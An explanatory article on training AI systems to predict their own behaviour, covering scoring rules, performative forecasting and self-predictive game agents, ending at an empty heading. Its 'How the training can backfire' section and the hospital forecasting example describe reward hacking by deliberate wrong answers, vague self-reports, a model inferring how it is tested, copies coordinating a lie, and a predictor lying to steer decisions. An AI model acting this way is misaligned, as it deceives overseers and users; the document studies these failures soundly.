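# Training AI systems to predict themselves: how the objectives work and how they backfire

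## What a self-prediction objective is

A self-prediction objective is a training rule that gives an AI system a better score the more closely its predictions about itself match what it then does or computes. The system can predict a future action, the chance that its answer will be right, or the numbers its neural network is about to compute internally. Researchers have used such objectives to train game-playing agents and language models (the systems behind chatbots).

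In a simple case, a researcher asks a language model whether its answer would be even or odd if it were given the sequence 1, 4, 6 and asked for the next number. The model replies "even". The researcher then starts a new conversation, gives the model the sequence, and asks for the next number. The model answers 2. Because 2 is even, the prediction was correct, and the training procedure awards a point. If the model had answered 7, it would have received no point.

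Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, trained language models on 30,000 examples built from questions like this one, though they used recorded answers and awarded no points. They call a model's response to the prompt itself its object-level behaviour, as opposed to what it says it would do. They asked about a property of the answer, such as its parity or its second letter, because a model asked to repeat the whole answer could ignore the "suppose" and simply continue the sequence. They also did not let the model write out any reasoning before it predicted, because it could have written down the answer and read off the parity.

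### Losses, rewards and forecasts

Training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. It adjusts them to lower a number called the loss or to raise a number called the reward. A loss with its sign flipped is a reward, and vice versa, so papers use whichever is convenient.

In supervised finetuning, developers further train a working model on pairs of questions and correct answers. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, which falls to zero as the model becomes certain of that answer. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs without being given the answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely.

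Developers often add self-prediction to other training as an auxiliary loss, a second loss that they add, with a weight λ, to the loss for the main task:

total loss = main loss + λ × self-prediction loss

A driving instructor uses the same arrangement when most of the marks are for driving and a few are for announcing each turn in advance. The pupil can neglect the announcements if they earn almost no marks, but if they earn most of the marks, the pupil may do best by driving only routes that are easy to announce.

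A self-prediction can also take the form of a probability. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she announced a 70% chance, and a model is well calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Calibration alone is a weak requirement, since a forecaster who announces the yearly average every morning also meets it. A proper scoring rule is stricter. It scores each stated probability against what happened, and the expected score is best when the stated probability is the true one. The best-known example is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the true chance of rain is 70%, a forecast of 0.7 scores 0.21 on average, while an overconfident forecast of certain rain scores 0.30.

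*Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues for training language models to be consistent with themselves, and treats a model's stated confidence as another description of its own behaviour. It proposes using a proper scoring rule to score that confidence against the share of correct answers the model gives in repeated attempts at the same question. Unlike the even-or-odd question, this requires an answer key from outside the model.

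### Two ways to raise the score

The general objective is short. Let x be a prompt and y the model's behaviour on it. Let q be a question about that behaviour and m the model's prediction in reply. A match score S(m, y) is high when the prediction fits the behaviour. Write θ for the weights, and p(y | x; θ) for the probability that a model with those weights produces y when given x. The objective is the expected match score, the average over many predictions and behaviours that the same model produces:

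J(θ) = E[ S(m, y) ]

*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) uses the negative of this objective as its loss. The model predicts without seeing the behaviour and behaves without seeing the prediction, so the probability of any pair (m, y) is p(m | q; θ) × p(y | x; θ). J is the sum of S(m, y) times this probability over all pairs.

To improve J, reinforcement learning follows its gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises J fastest. Since θ appears in both factors, the product rule gives two terms. With the identity ∇p = p ∇log p, they become averages that a developer can estimate from samples:

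∇J = E[ S(m, y) ∇log p(m | q; θ) ] + E[ S(m, y) ∇log p(y | x; θ) ]

The left-hand term, the prediction gradient, changes the model's predictions about itself by making those that matched its behaviour more likely. The right-hand term, the behaviour gradient, changes what the model does by making behaviour that matched the predictions more likely. The score J can therefore rise because the predictions have become more accurate or because the behaviour has become easier to predict, and J alone doesn't distinguish between the two.

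Changing the model's behaviour can raise agreement much more than changing its predictions. Suppose the model continues the sequence with an even number 60% of the time and predicts "even" 90% of the time. The two agree when both are even (0.9 × 0.6) or both odd (0.1 × 0.4), which makes 58%. Training only the predictions can raise agreement to at most 60%, by making the model always predict "even", while training only the behaviour can raise it to 90%, by making the model always produce an even number. Near the starting point, one extra percentage point of even numbers adds 0.8 points of agreement, while one extra percentage point of "even" predictions adds 0.2. A model that always predicts "even" and always produces an even number gets a perfect score, as does one that does the same with "odd", even if the numbers don't correctly continue the sequence.

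A proper scoring rule does not remove the problem. If the model produces an even number with probability b and states the probability r, its expected Brier score is

(r − b)² + b(1 − b)

An honest prediction makes the left-hand term zero. The remaining term depends only on the model's behaviour and is zero only when b is 0 or 1, meaning the model no longer varies its answer. The rule elicits honest predictions from a weather forecaster, who cannot influence the weather, but a model that predicts itself can influence the behaviour it is predicting.

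Developers can also drop one of the two terms. Self-CTRL (Pres and colleagues) sometimes holds the sampled behaviour fixed and updates only the explanation, sometimes does the reverse, and sometimes mixes the two with a weight. A developer who likes the rules the model states may want to update only the behaviour so that the model keeps to them, but this is unhelpful if the goal was an accurate report.

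### Training on a record

Binder and colleagues avoided the behaviour gradient in a different way. They ran the model, wrote down what it did, turned the record into question-and-answer pairs, and finetuned the model on those. For a recorded answer m*, the loss is

−log p(m* | q; θ)

and m* is a constant. The loss has no behaviour term, so nothing in it pays the model for becoming simpler or more regular.

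Training a model to predict its behaviour can still change that behaviour. The weights that produce the answer "even" to a question about the sequence also produce the 2 in reply to the sequence itself, so an update aimed at the first answer can alter the second. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) finetuned four models on records of their own behaviour. They explain that "self-knowledge and the policy share weights", where the policy is whatever determines how a model acts. Behavioural drift is a change in object-level behaviour caused by training meant to change only the self-predictions. Binder and colleagues saw a small shift of this kind in their own models. When they trained a second model to predict the first, they therefore used the first model's behaviour after finetuning, because the earlier record was out of date.

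The common remedy is KL regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model's output probabilities close to those of an earlier version. It works like a contract that lets a restaurant's new chef change the menu but charges for every departure from the old one. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities and is zero when they are identical. If the old model gave an even number 70% of the time and the new one still does, the penalty is 0. At 90% it is about 0.15, and at 99% about 0.78, because the new model has almost ruled out something that the old one did fairly often. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, who train models to say how their answer would change if part of the prompt were missing, use the sum

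loss = prediction loss on the record + λ × average KL penalty on behaviour

In their experiments, the penalty reduced drift but did not eliminate it. The Self-CTRL experiments needed a similar anchor even in runs that updated only the explanations, as one would expect if the problem comes from the weights rather than the loss.

### How the training can backfire

Training of this kind can fail in four ways, and a good score rules out none of them.

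The model may simplify or change its behaviour to fit its predictions. The always-even model does this, as does a chatbot that predicts it will refuse every request and then does so. Pres and colleagues anticipated the chatbot's solution and added an extra reward to discourage it. They also warn that their method may discourage strategies that work well but are hard to put into words. A related problem is called confidence reward hacking. If accurate confidence is rewarded more than attempting the question, a model can get the reward by deliberately answering wrongly and reporting zero confidence. To check whether their models had merely become more predictable, Binder and colleagues chose prompts whose answers were about as varied after training as before, and their results held.

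Behaviour may drift away from the record. The model then describes, perhaps very accurately, the model that it used to be.

Predictions may become too vague to be wrong. In the Self-CTRL work, models often moved towards reporting that they followed the principle "be safe" in every situation. Almost any response fits that principle under some reading of "safe", so the match score is high, but a user learns nothing about which requests the model will refuse. This can happen with the behaviour gradient switched off and without any drift, because the match score gives a vague prediction as much credit as a precise one.

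A model might use its self-knowledge strategically. Binder and colleagues describe how self-prediction might increase situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, such as whether it is in training, under test or in use. A model with detailed knowledge of its own abilities and habits could infer how its developers test it, and two copies of a model could tell the same lie, each by working out what the other would say. Pres and colleagues, in their position paper, accept that a model with a stable picture of itself might anticipate oversight. But they expect training for consistency to help the overseers more, since deception is harder to keep up when a model's statements have to match its actions across many situations. This has not yet been measured, and it assumes that the checks cover the situations in which a model would have something to hide.

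### Why developers want it

The labels are cheap to produce, because running the model shows whether its answer would have been even, and no person has to judge anything. Harder questions cost more. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) uses an automated investigator to find out which edits to a prompt change a model's behaviour. Each investigation costs roughly one to two dollars with a leading model and less than a tenth of that with a cheaper one. The label still comes from running the edited prompt, so it does not depend on the investigator's judgement.

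The larger attraction is that people could ask a model what it would do. Tests cover only a small part of the situations a model will encounter in use, and long tasks with tools and several participants are especially hard to set up. Users already question language models in plain words, so if a model's self-descriptions were trustworthy, people could get them without any new method. Binder and colleagues hope that such a model could eventually report goals or dispositions that its makers never intended and could not work out from the training data.

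Without special training, models predict their own behavior badly. Blandfort and Pawar described test situations to twelve models, asked each how often it would behave in a certain way, and compared the replies with measured rates. The correlation averaged 0.04, where 1 would be perfect and 0 would mean no relationship. A self-prediction objective rewards a model for keeping track of its own tendencies, which, they point out, nothing in ordinary training does.

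Binder and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues both raise the objection to their own work that if you can run the model to make the label, you can run it to get the answer and don't need the prediction. The practical value of the training therefore depends on whether the skill carries over from cases that are easy to check to cases that nobody can run in advance because they are too rare, expensive or dangerous.

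Even in the easy cases, a higher score needs interpreting. Running the model again after training shows whether its behaviour has changed. A cross-prediction test helps to show where the accuracy comes from. Researchers train a second model on the same behavioural data and see whether it predicts the first model as well as the first predicts itself. If the first model does better, it may have privileged access, meaning information about itself that the second model lacks. If it does no better, an outside observer with the same data could have predicted its behaviour just as well. Training that raises the score may improve oversight of the model, change the behaviour that the model was supposed to predict, or give the model knowledge that it could use strategically, and a single training run can do all three.

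## Paying an agent to forecast its own choices

A self-prediction objective can also be given to a person. An employer can ask a worker in the evening what she will do the next day, and pay her according to how accurate her forecast was. Oka, Todo and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting Own Action*, studied this arrangement for crowdsourcing, where a requester hires many people online for small jobs. In their example, a worker will photograph a place either in the daytime or at night. The requester wants to know which, but the worker can only give probabilities because her choice depends on the weather.

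The worker, unlike a weather forecaster, controls the event she is forecasting, so she can earn a good score either by describing her plans accurately or by changing them.

### The model

The worker knows the chance of each kind of weather and what each action is worth to her in each kind. In the evening she declares a probability for each action, and these probabilities determine how much the requester will pay her for each one. The next day she sees the weather and takes the action whose value to her plus payment is highest.

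Write π for the probabilities she declares, and a for the probabilities that her plan really gives to each action. If R_i(π) is the payment for taking action i after declaring π, her expected total is

total = expected value of the plan + Σ a_i R_i(π)

Under a strictly proper rule, the sum on the right is largest only when the agent declares π = a. Oka and colleagues mostly use the spherical rule, R_i(π) = α π_i / √(Σ π_k²), where α is the largest possible payment.

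In their example, the probability is 0.7 for sun, 0.2 for cloud and 0.1 for rain. Working in the daytime is worth 10 to her in sun, 5 under cloud and 0 in rain, and working at night is worth 0, 5 and 8. With α = 5, her best plan is to work at night only if it rains, and to declare a 90% chance of working in the daytime. The requester will then pay her 4.97 for daytime work and 0.55 for night work. If it rains, she gets a total of 8.55 from night work and 4.97 from daytime work, so she works at night as planned.

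If the requester doubles the maximum payment to 10, the worker's best option is to declare that she will certainly work in the daytime. She then earns a payment of 10 for working in the daytime and nothing for working at night. Even when it rains, she works in the daytime to get the 10, although the night shift would have been worth 8 to her without any payment. Her forecast is perfect because she no longer takes the weather into account.

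### Why the best forecast comes true

Oka and colleagues call a declaration self-fulfilling if it matches the worker's plan and she still wants to follow the plan once she sees the weather. They prove that her best declaration is always self-fulfilling under a strictly proper rule. If her best declaration did not match her plan, she could keep the plan and declare its true probabilities instead. She would raise her expected payment and lose nothing, so the original declaration wasn't the best. If she would rather depart from the plan in some weather, she could have included that departure in the plan from the start and expected a higher total.

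They also prove the converse, that if the rule is not strictly proper, some worker's best declaration is not self-fulfilling. Their example is a worker with an overwhelming reason to take a different action in each kind of weather. No payment can change what she does, so she picks whichever declaration pays best, and a rule that is not strictly proper pays her at least as much for a false declaration as for the true one.

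The proof assumes that the worker is right about how likely each kind of weather is and can find her best plan. She never needs to choose at random, so the number of plans is finite, but eight actions and eight kinds of weather give more than 16 million. Oka and colleagues offer a shortcut. The worker starts from any declaration, finds the best action in each kind of weather given the payments, declares the resulting probabilities, and repeats until nothing changes. The procedure always stops at a self-fulfilling declaration, though not always the best one. In their simulations it took about two rounds and reached more than 92% of the best possible total.

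### A commuter in the rain

A smaller example shows when the payment changes behaviour. Each evening, a commuter states a probability r that she will cycle to work the next day. It rains with probability 0.3. On dry days she always cycles, and in the rain driving is worth g more to her than cycling. She incurs a Brier penalty of w(r − y)², where y is 1 if she cycles and 0 if she drives, and w scales the penalty.

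If she adapts to the weather, she cycles on 70% of days, and her best forecast is 0.7. The penalty is 0.09w on a dry day and 0.49w on a wet one, which averages 0.21w. She gains g on three days in ten, so adapting is worth 0.3g − 0.21w. If she always cycles and forecasts 1, she gains nothing and pays nothing. She therefore does better to cycle in the rain whenever

0.3g < 0.21w, that is, whenever g < 0.7w

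With w = 1 and g = 0.5, adapting would gain her 0.15 and lose her 0.21, so she doesn't adapt, and she gets wet when it rains. Her average Brier score improves from 0.21 to a perfect 0 because she no longer responds to the rain. She already knew exactly what she would do in each kind of weather, but someone who looked only at her forecasting record would conclude that she had come to know herself better. Raising w to get more accurate forecasts would give her even more reason to ignore the rain.

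Her forecast can also be self-fulfilling without being the best one. On a wet morning, driving raises her penalty by w(2r − 1), from w(1 − r)² to wr². She therefore drives when g is above 0.4w if she forecast 0.7 the night before, but only when g is above w if she forecast 1.

| Value of driving in the rain | Does a forecast of 0.7 fulfil itself? | Does a forecast of 1 fulfil itself? | Best plan |
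|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.4w | no | yes | always cycle |
| 0.4w to 0.7w | yes | yes | always cycle |
| 0.7w to w | yes | yes | drive in the rain |
| above w | yes | no | drive in the rain |

At g = 0.5 and w = 1, both forecasts are self-fulfilling, and which one she makes depends on how she searches. If she starts from her old habits and uses the shortcut, she forecasts 0.7, finds that she still prefers to drive in the rain, and keeps that forecast. If she compares whole plans, she switches to cycling every day. Training by small gradient steps from 0.7 would also leave her there, because driving slightly less often in the rain makes her worse off, even though giving it up completely would make her better off. Weak optimisation can therefore leave behaviour unchanged when a more thorough search would change it. If g is below 0.4w, however, even the shortcut leads her to cycle in the rain.

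### Why a proper rule rewards regular habits

The same problem arises under any strictly proper scoring rule, not only the Brier rule. If an agent takes an action with probability b, the expected score for any fixed forecast is a straight line in b, because it averages the scores for acting and not acting, weighted by their probabilities. A strictly proper rule makes the honest forecast the best one at every b, so the honest forecast's expected score follows the upper edge of all these lines. That edge is convex, meaning that it sags below the straight line joining any two of its points. Under the Brier rule it is −b(1 − b), which is 0 when b is 0 or 1, −0.21 when b is 0.7 and −0.25 when b is 0.5.

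An agent that sometimes does one thing and sometimes another sits in the sag. It scores less than the average of what it would get by always doing the first and by always doing the second. So it has a reason to vary its behaviour only if the variation earns something elsewhere, as driving in the rain does for the commuter. (The same incentive can lead to confidence reward hacking.)

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) builds on Gneiting and Raftery's 2007 proof that a scoring rule is strictly proper exactly when its best attainable expected score is a strictly convex function of the outcome probabilities. A rule that gave every honest forecast the same expected score would make this function constant, so it could not be strictly proper. Switching from the Brier rule to a logarithmic or spherical one changes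 how much the function curves but can't make it flat.

In simulations by Oka and colleagues, larger payments led agents to declare fewer actions possible. The researchers then gave every action a new random value, creating a situation the agents had not foreseen. The larger the payment, the more often the agents kept to an action they had declared possible. That predictability would help a bus company plan its services, but it is less desirable in an agent that should change course when something unexpected happens.

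### When the forecast itself moves the outcome

Some forecasters take no later action themselves, but people react to what they announce. If an economist predicts high inflation, people may buy goods early and push prices up. Researchers call such forecasts performative. They matter for AI safety because one proposal for very capable AI is to build an oracle, a system that only makes predictions and pursues no goals of its own, but its predictions can still influence events if people listen to them.

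Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, models an event that would happen with probability p if nobody forecast it. A forecast of r changes the probability to

αr + (1 − α)p

where α, between 0 and 1, measures how far the world follows the forecast. (It has nothing to do with the α in the payment rule.) If the expert forecasts r = p, the probability stays at p and the forecast is exactly right. Chan proves that this honest forecast is nevertheless not the best-scoring one under any strictly proper rule, unless p is 0, 0.5 or 1 or the forecast has no influence. Under the Brier rule, with α below one half, the best forecast is

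r = p + α(2p − 1)/(2 − 4α)

cut off at 0 and 1. Take an event with p = 0.7. With α = 0.2, the expert does best to announce about 0.77, which moves the true probability only to 0.71. With α = 0.4, the best announcement is that the event is certain, and its true probability is then 0.82.

The reason is that a small enough lie always gains the expert more than it loses. Shifting an honest forecast by a small amount ε reduces accuracy by an amount proportional to ε², but makes the event more predictable by an amount proportional to ε.

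Oesterheld and colleagues allow any relation f between a forecast and the probability that the forecaster believes will result from it. A fixed point is a forecast that equals this resulting probability, and there can be several. In their example, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be correct if published. A forecaster scored with a Brier penalty would prefer 10% or 90% to 60%, because the expected penalty is 0.09 instead of 0.24. The penalty is the same at 10% and 90%, so the score gives the forecaster no reason to choose the forecast that makes a run less likely.

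Such a forecaster usually won't report a fixed point. For every strictly proper rule, there is a world that follows the forecast almost, but not quite, one for one, and has a single fixed point, yet some other report scores higher. If f is a randomly drawn smooth function, then under mild conditions the best report short of certainty has probability zero of being a fixed point. In simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 random worlds, the best report missed the resulting probabilities by an average of 0.10, measured as straight-line distance. With only two outcomes, a specially built rule can make the error as small as one likes, but it then penalizes mistakes at some probabilities exponentially more than the same mistakes at others. No rule can make the error arbitrarily small with three or more outcomes.

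This seems to contradict Oka and colleagues, whose worker always makes an accurate forecast. The difference, as Oesterheld and colleagues note, is that the worker acts after making her prediction. She chooses both the forecast and the action, so if she wants daytime work to be more likely, she can decide to work in the daytime and truthfully report that decision. The economist chooses only the forecast, so an economist who wants higher inflation has to announce a higher number than the one that will come true. Both have the same reason to make the event more predictable, but the worker has to change her behaviour to do it, while the economist has to give up some accuracy.

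A language model trained to predict itself resembles both the worker and the economist. Like the worker, it can change its behaviour directly. But it uses the same weights to predict and to act, so an update to its predictions can also change its behaviour, much as the economist's announcement moves prices. In that case, even the highest attainable score doesn't guarantee perfect accuracy.

### Scoring that does not reward predictability

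Chan's remedy is to pay the expert a fixed fee and fine them if an audit finds they misreported. Honest forecasting is then optimal if the chance of being caught grows with the size of the lie. The scheme requires an auditor who can tell what the honest forecast would have been, and Chan doesn't see how to impose the fine on an algorithm.

Another approach is to ask for a separate forecast under each condition. The commuter would state how likely she is to cycle if it is dry and how likely if it rains. She would answer 1 and 0, cycle only when it is dry, and incur no penalty. This works because the forecast doesn't affect which condition occurs. But the requester must be able to observe the condition and must have anticipated everything the agent might respond to.

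Rewarding a system for accurate forecasts can fail when people use the forecasts to decide what to do. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without the care and a 20% risk with it. A system that predicts a single number scores best by forecasting exactly 70%. The patients then get no extra care and 90% of them die, but the system's expected Brier penalty is only 0.13. Any higher forecast would bring the care and a penalty of at least 0.41. If the hospital instead asks for one forecast with the care and one without, the honest answers are 20% and 90%. The hospital then gives the care, and the system's expected penalty is 0.16. The system can reduce this to 0.09 by claiming that the care would raise the risk above 90%, which persuades the hospital not to give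 it. The lie goes undetected because these patients never receive the care.

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, prove that this problem is general: if forecasts can influence which condition arises in arbitrary ways, ordinary scoring rules can't guarantee honest answers. They propose charging only for the forecaster's error, which is the (r − b)² part of the expected Brier penalty, and leaving out the b(1 − b) part. If the same situation occurs n times and the event happens in a share s of them, then

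(s − r)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1)

equals (r − b)² on average. A commuter facing this charge could forecast 0.7, drive in the rain, and expect to pay nothing.

The formula assumes that the n outcomes are independent, but a person can deliberately violate that assumption. If the commuter forecasts 0.7 and makes sure to cycle on exactly seven days out of ten, the formula gives about −0.023, so she earns a small bonus for meeting a quota instead of deciding by the weather. A language model answering the same prompt in ten separate conversations can't keep count across them, so the method suits it better. But the method removes only the reward for being predictable. A model that gives an even number 60% of the time and predicts 90% can still reach a perfect score by changing either its forecast or how often it gives even numbers.

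### Setting two predictors against each other

Hudson's remedy, which does not need repeated outcomes, uses two predictors. Each makes a forecast for every action that a decision maker might take, and receives its own score minus the other's. Under the Brier rule, the b(1 − b) term is the same for both and cancels. Neither gains by steering the decision maker towards a predictable action, because that would raise the other's score just as much.

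Suppose both systems in the hospital example claim a 95% risk with the extra care. Either could switch to the honest 20%. If the hospital believes the more favourable forecast for each treatment, it then gives the care, and the honest system outscores its rival by 0.75², or about 0.56, so the joint lie is unstable. Hudson proves that with a suitable decision rule the best action is chosen in every equilibrium, and that among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this zero-sum kind can achieve this. The proof assumes at least two predictors with the same correct beliefs, and a separate decision-maker who sticks to the rule.

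Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated decision maker mostly chose the actions that looked best according to the forecasts. Hudson let the training signal pass through that choice so that models could learn to influence it. Models trained in the ordinary way became the most accurate about the actions the decision maker took, but their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. Zero-sum training kept improving both accuracy across all actions and the decision maker's results. It also reduced manipulation a model had already learned. This is good evidence that the mechanism works when its assumptions hold, but the setting is tiny and the predictors never choose actions themselves.

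Suppose the commuter and a friend make sealed forecasts of whether she will cycle, and she pays him w times her squared error minus his. If both forecast 0.7, their errors cancel whatever she does, so she drives in the rain and keeps her gain of 0.15. She could instead secretly plan to cycle every day and forecast 1. With w = 1 this would win her only 0.09 from her friend, so she still drives in the rain, but with w = 2 it would win her 0.18, so she switches. Once he catches on and forecasts 1, she does best to forecast 0.7 and drive in the rain again. Competition removes her reason to be predictable but gives her a reason to surprise her friend. Hudson's predictors can't surprise each other this way, because they don't control what happens after the decision maker has chosen an action.

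A developer could avoid the contest by using a frozen copy of the model as the rival, as Hudson did in one version of the experiment. The two copies make the same predictions on average, so any change in behaviour raises both scores equally and the behaviour gradient averages to zero. That leaves only the prediction gradient, which is simpler to get by training on a record of past behaviour. Behaviour could still drift with either method.

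## Game-playing agents that predict their own next internal state

An agent can predict what its own neural network will compute next. Researchers have mainly used this kind of self-prediction to help agents learn games from less experience. The predictions are lists of numbers that nobody reads, and they are used to improve the network during training.

### Why agents need extra tasks

A reinforcement learning agent learns from reward, and in many games reward is rare. In one maze from Labyrinth, a set of three-dimensional game levels, an agent gets 1 point for each apple and 10 for reaching the goal. An untrained agent may wander for a long time without finding either, and until it does, it has no reward from which to learn to recognise walls or turn corners. But the picture on the screen changes at almost every step, so researchers can use it to give the agent extra tasks to learn from.

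Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, built an agent called UNREAL on this idea. They took A3C, a leading learning algorithm of the time, and added three auxiliary losses:

total loss = A3C loss + λ₁ × pixel control loss + λ₂ × reward prediction loss + λ₃ × value replay loss

For pixel control, the network learned which actions would most change each cell of a 20 by 20 grid laid over the picture. For reward prediction, it looked at three frames and predicted whether the next reward would be positive, negative or zero. Half of these examples contained a reward, however rare rewards were in play. For value replay, it practised estimating future reward from stored recent experience. Pixel control helps because it trains layers of the network that the agent also uses to choose its actions, even though the agent never follows the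 actions it learns for pixel control.

Across 13 Labyrinth levels, UNREAL averaged 87% of an expert human's score, compared with 54% for A3C alone. It also reached A3C's best score in about a tenth as many steps. On random mazes, adding the task of reconstructing the picture sped up early learning but lowered the final score. Predicting how the pixels would change worked better, and learning to control the changes worked best. Jaderberg and colleagues suspect that reconstruction put too much weight on irrelevant parts of the picture.

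They also tried rewarding the agent for activating its own hidden units, the numbers that the network computes between input and output. This helped on the one level where they tested it. The agent was learning to control its internal state but did not yet have to predict it.

### Rolling the code forward

In *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations*, Schwarzer, Anand and colleagues (2020) trained an agent to predict its own next internal state. The agent plays Atari video games from the screen. The first part of its network, the encoder, turns each picture into a list of numbers, or code (papers call it a representation or latent state). The rest of the network uses the code to estimate how much future reward each action will bring.

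The method, known as SPR, trains the encoder on stored stretches of play:

1. The encoder computes a code z for a screen.
2. A second network, the transition model, takes z and the action that the agent took, and predicts the next code. It then takes its own prediction and the next action, and continues in this way for five steps without seeing the later screens.
3. A copy of the encoder, called the target encoder, computes the codes of the five screens that actually followed.
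4. Further layers convert the predicted and actual codes into shorter lists, ŷ and y, and the loss compares them.

The loss is

SPR loss = −[cos(ŷ₁, y₁) + … + cos(ŷ₅, y₅)]

The cosine is 1 if two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles, so perfect prediction gives a loss of −5. The agent minimises its ordinary reinforcement learning loss plus twice this prediction loss.

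Training does not adjust the target encoder directly. After each update, its weights move towards those of the main encoder:

target weights ← τ × target weights + (1 − τ) × encoder weights

With τ = 0.99, the target encoder's weights move 1% of the way toward the current encoder's weights at each update. With τ = 0, the target encoder is the same as the current encoder, but training still treats its output as a constant. Researchers call this a stop-gradient.

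Schwarzer and colleagues gave the agent 100,000 steps in each of 26 games, or about two hours of play per game. The usual budget is 50 million steps, or about 39 days. On a scale where random play scores 0 and an expert human scores 1, the agent's median score was 0.415, compared with 0.268 for the best earlier method. It beat the human experts on seven games. The same agent scored 0.346 without self-prediction, so some of the gain came from other improvements. All the versions below also trained on slightly shifted and brightened or darkened copies of the screens.

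| Version of the agent | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.415 | 0.704 |
| No self-prediction | 0.346 | 0.480 |
| Predicts only one step ahead | 0.301 | 0.570 |
| Only matches altered copies of the same screen | 0.271 | 0.507 |
| No stop-gradient on the target | 0.278 | 0.515 |
| Compares the codes without the further layers | 0.171 | 0.437 |
| Squared error instead of the cosine | 0.040 | 0.047 |

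Schwarzer and colleagues warn that a handful of games can determine the median. Three of the five weakened versions still had a higher mean score than the agent without self-prediction. But the version with squared error did barely better than random play, so a badly designed self-prediction loss can make an agent perform much worse than it would without one.

### A perfect score from a useless code

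If the encoder gives every screen the same code, the transition model can always predict the next code perfectly, but the agent can't tell one screen from another. Researchers call this representation collapse. The model that always answers with an even number also makes prediction easy, but through its answers instead of its internal codes. A chatbot that describes itself too vaguely to be wrong does something similar.

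A small example shows how training can lead there. Suppose an agent wanders between two rooms. At each step it stays where it is with probability 0.9 and changes rooms with probability 0.1. The encoder gives the first room the code s and the second room −s, and the predictor multiplies the current code by a number p. The loss is the average of

(p × current code − next code)²

The best p is 0.8, because the next code is the same nine times in ten and the opposite once in ten. The loss is then 0.9 × (0.2s)² + 0.1 × (1.8s)² = 0.36s². Reducing s from 1 to 0.1 cuts the loss by 99%, from 0.36 to 0.0036, but the agent is no better at predicting which room it will be in. At s = 0 the loss is zero and both rooms have the same code.

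With a cosine loss, shrinking the code no longer lowers the loss, because cosine similarity doesn't depend on length. But an encoder that assigns the code 1 to both rooms still gets a perfect score.

### Why the fixes work

The encoder produces both the code that the prediction starts from and the target code that it has to match. The gradient therefore has two parts, like the prediction gradient and the behaviour gradient of a model that predicts its own answers. The first part makes the current code more useful for prediction, and the second makes the next code easier to predict. A stop-gradient on the target removes the second part.

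Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, show that a stop-gradient prevents collapse if the predictor also learns faster than the encoder. In the two-room example, the slope of the loss with respect to s, with the target held fixed, is

2ps(p − 0.8)

If the predictor p is at its best value of 0.8, the slope is zero, so training doesn't shrink the code. If p is 0.9, the predictions are too large, and training reduces them by shrinking the code. If p is 0.5, training enlarges the code. Without the stop-gradient, the slope at p = 0.8 is 0.72s, so training keeps shrinking the code towards zero.

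The general proof is short. Let Φ be a table with one row for each state of the game and one column for each number in the code. Each column is a feature, such as "which room". A linear predictor P multiplies the code. Once P is the best possible predictor, the errors that remain are at right angles to every feature, as they are in ordinary linear regression. With a stop-gradient, the encoder moves its features only along these errors, so each movement is at right angles to all the existing features:

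Φᵀ (dΦ/dt) = 0, and therefore d(ΦᵀΦ)/dt = 0

The table ΦᵀΦ contains the lengths of the features and the angles between them. Since it stays constant, the features can rotate together, but they cannot shrink to nothing or merge into one.

This does not protect a single-number code. In the two-room example, the feature (1, −1) can rotate to (1, 1) without changing its length, and after a small nudge it will, because a constant is the easiest thing to predict. A code with two numbers is safe if its features start at right angles. One of them may become constant, but the other must still distinguish the rooms.

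Tang and colleagues also worked out which features stay in the code. They assumed the agent's way of acting is fixed and every move between two states is as likely as the reverse move. Training then pushes the code towards the features that are most predictable from one step to the next, although it can get stuck on the way. Each feature's strength is an eigenvalue of the table of transition probabilities. A constant feature has strength 1, the agent's room has strength 0.8, and a light that flickers at random has strength 0. Dropping the flicker usually helps, but by the same reasoning, a slowly changing background would stay in the code even if it had nothing to do with the score.

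The proof assumes a linear encoder and infinitely small training steps. In simulations with ordinary-sized steps, Tang and colleagues saw partial collapse even with both fixes, though the features still captured much of how states followed one another.

*Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) extended the proof to agents that choose actions and see only part of their surroundings. It also tested larger, nonlinear networks on simulated robots. Each code had 50 numbers and initially varied in 50 independent directions. Without a stop-gradient, the number of independent directions fell sharply and the robots earned less reward. On 20 grid-world tasks, only a slowly updated target encoder preserved the variety of the codes. With a stop-gradient on the current encoder, the codes lost some variety, which the linear theory does not explain.

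The theory also leaves out the reward. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest that learning from reward helps prevent collapse in their agent, because an agent can't estimate the value of different screens if it gives them all the same code. This would explain why their agent did best with τ = 0 when it trained on altered screens, even though a related image-recognition method learns badly with that setting.

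Predicting a code can be easier than predicting a whole picture because the code can leave things out. When Ni and colleagues added as many as 256 random numbers to the robots' observations, agents that predicted their next observation got worse much faster than agents that predicted their next code. Predicting the observation worked better on the grid-world tasks, where the pictures were clean and rewards were rare.

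### Latent self-prediction in 2025 and 2026

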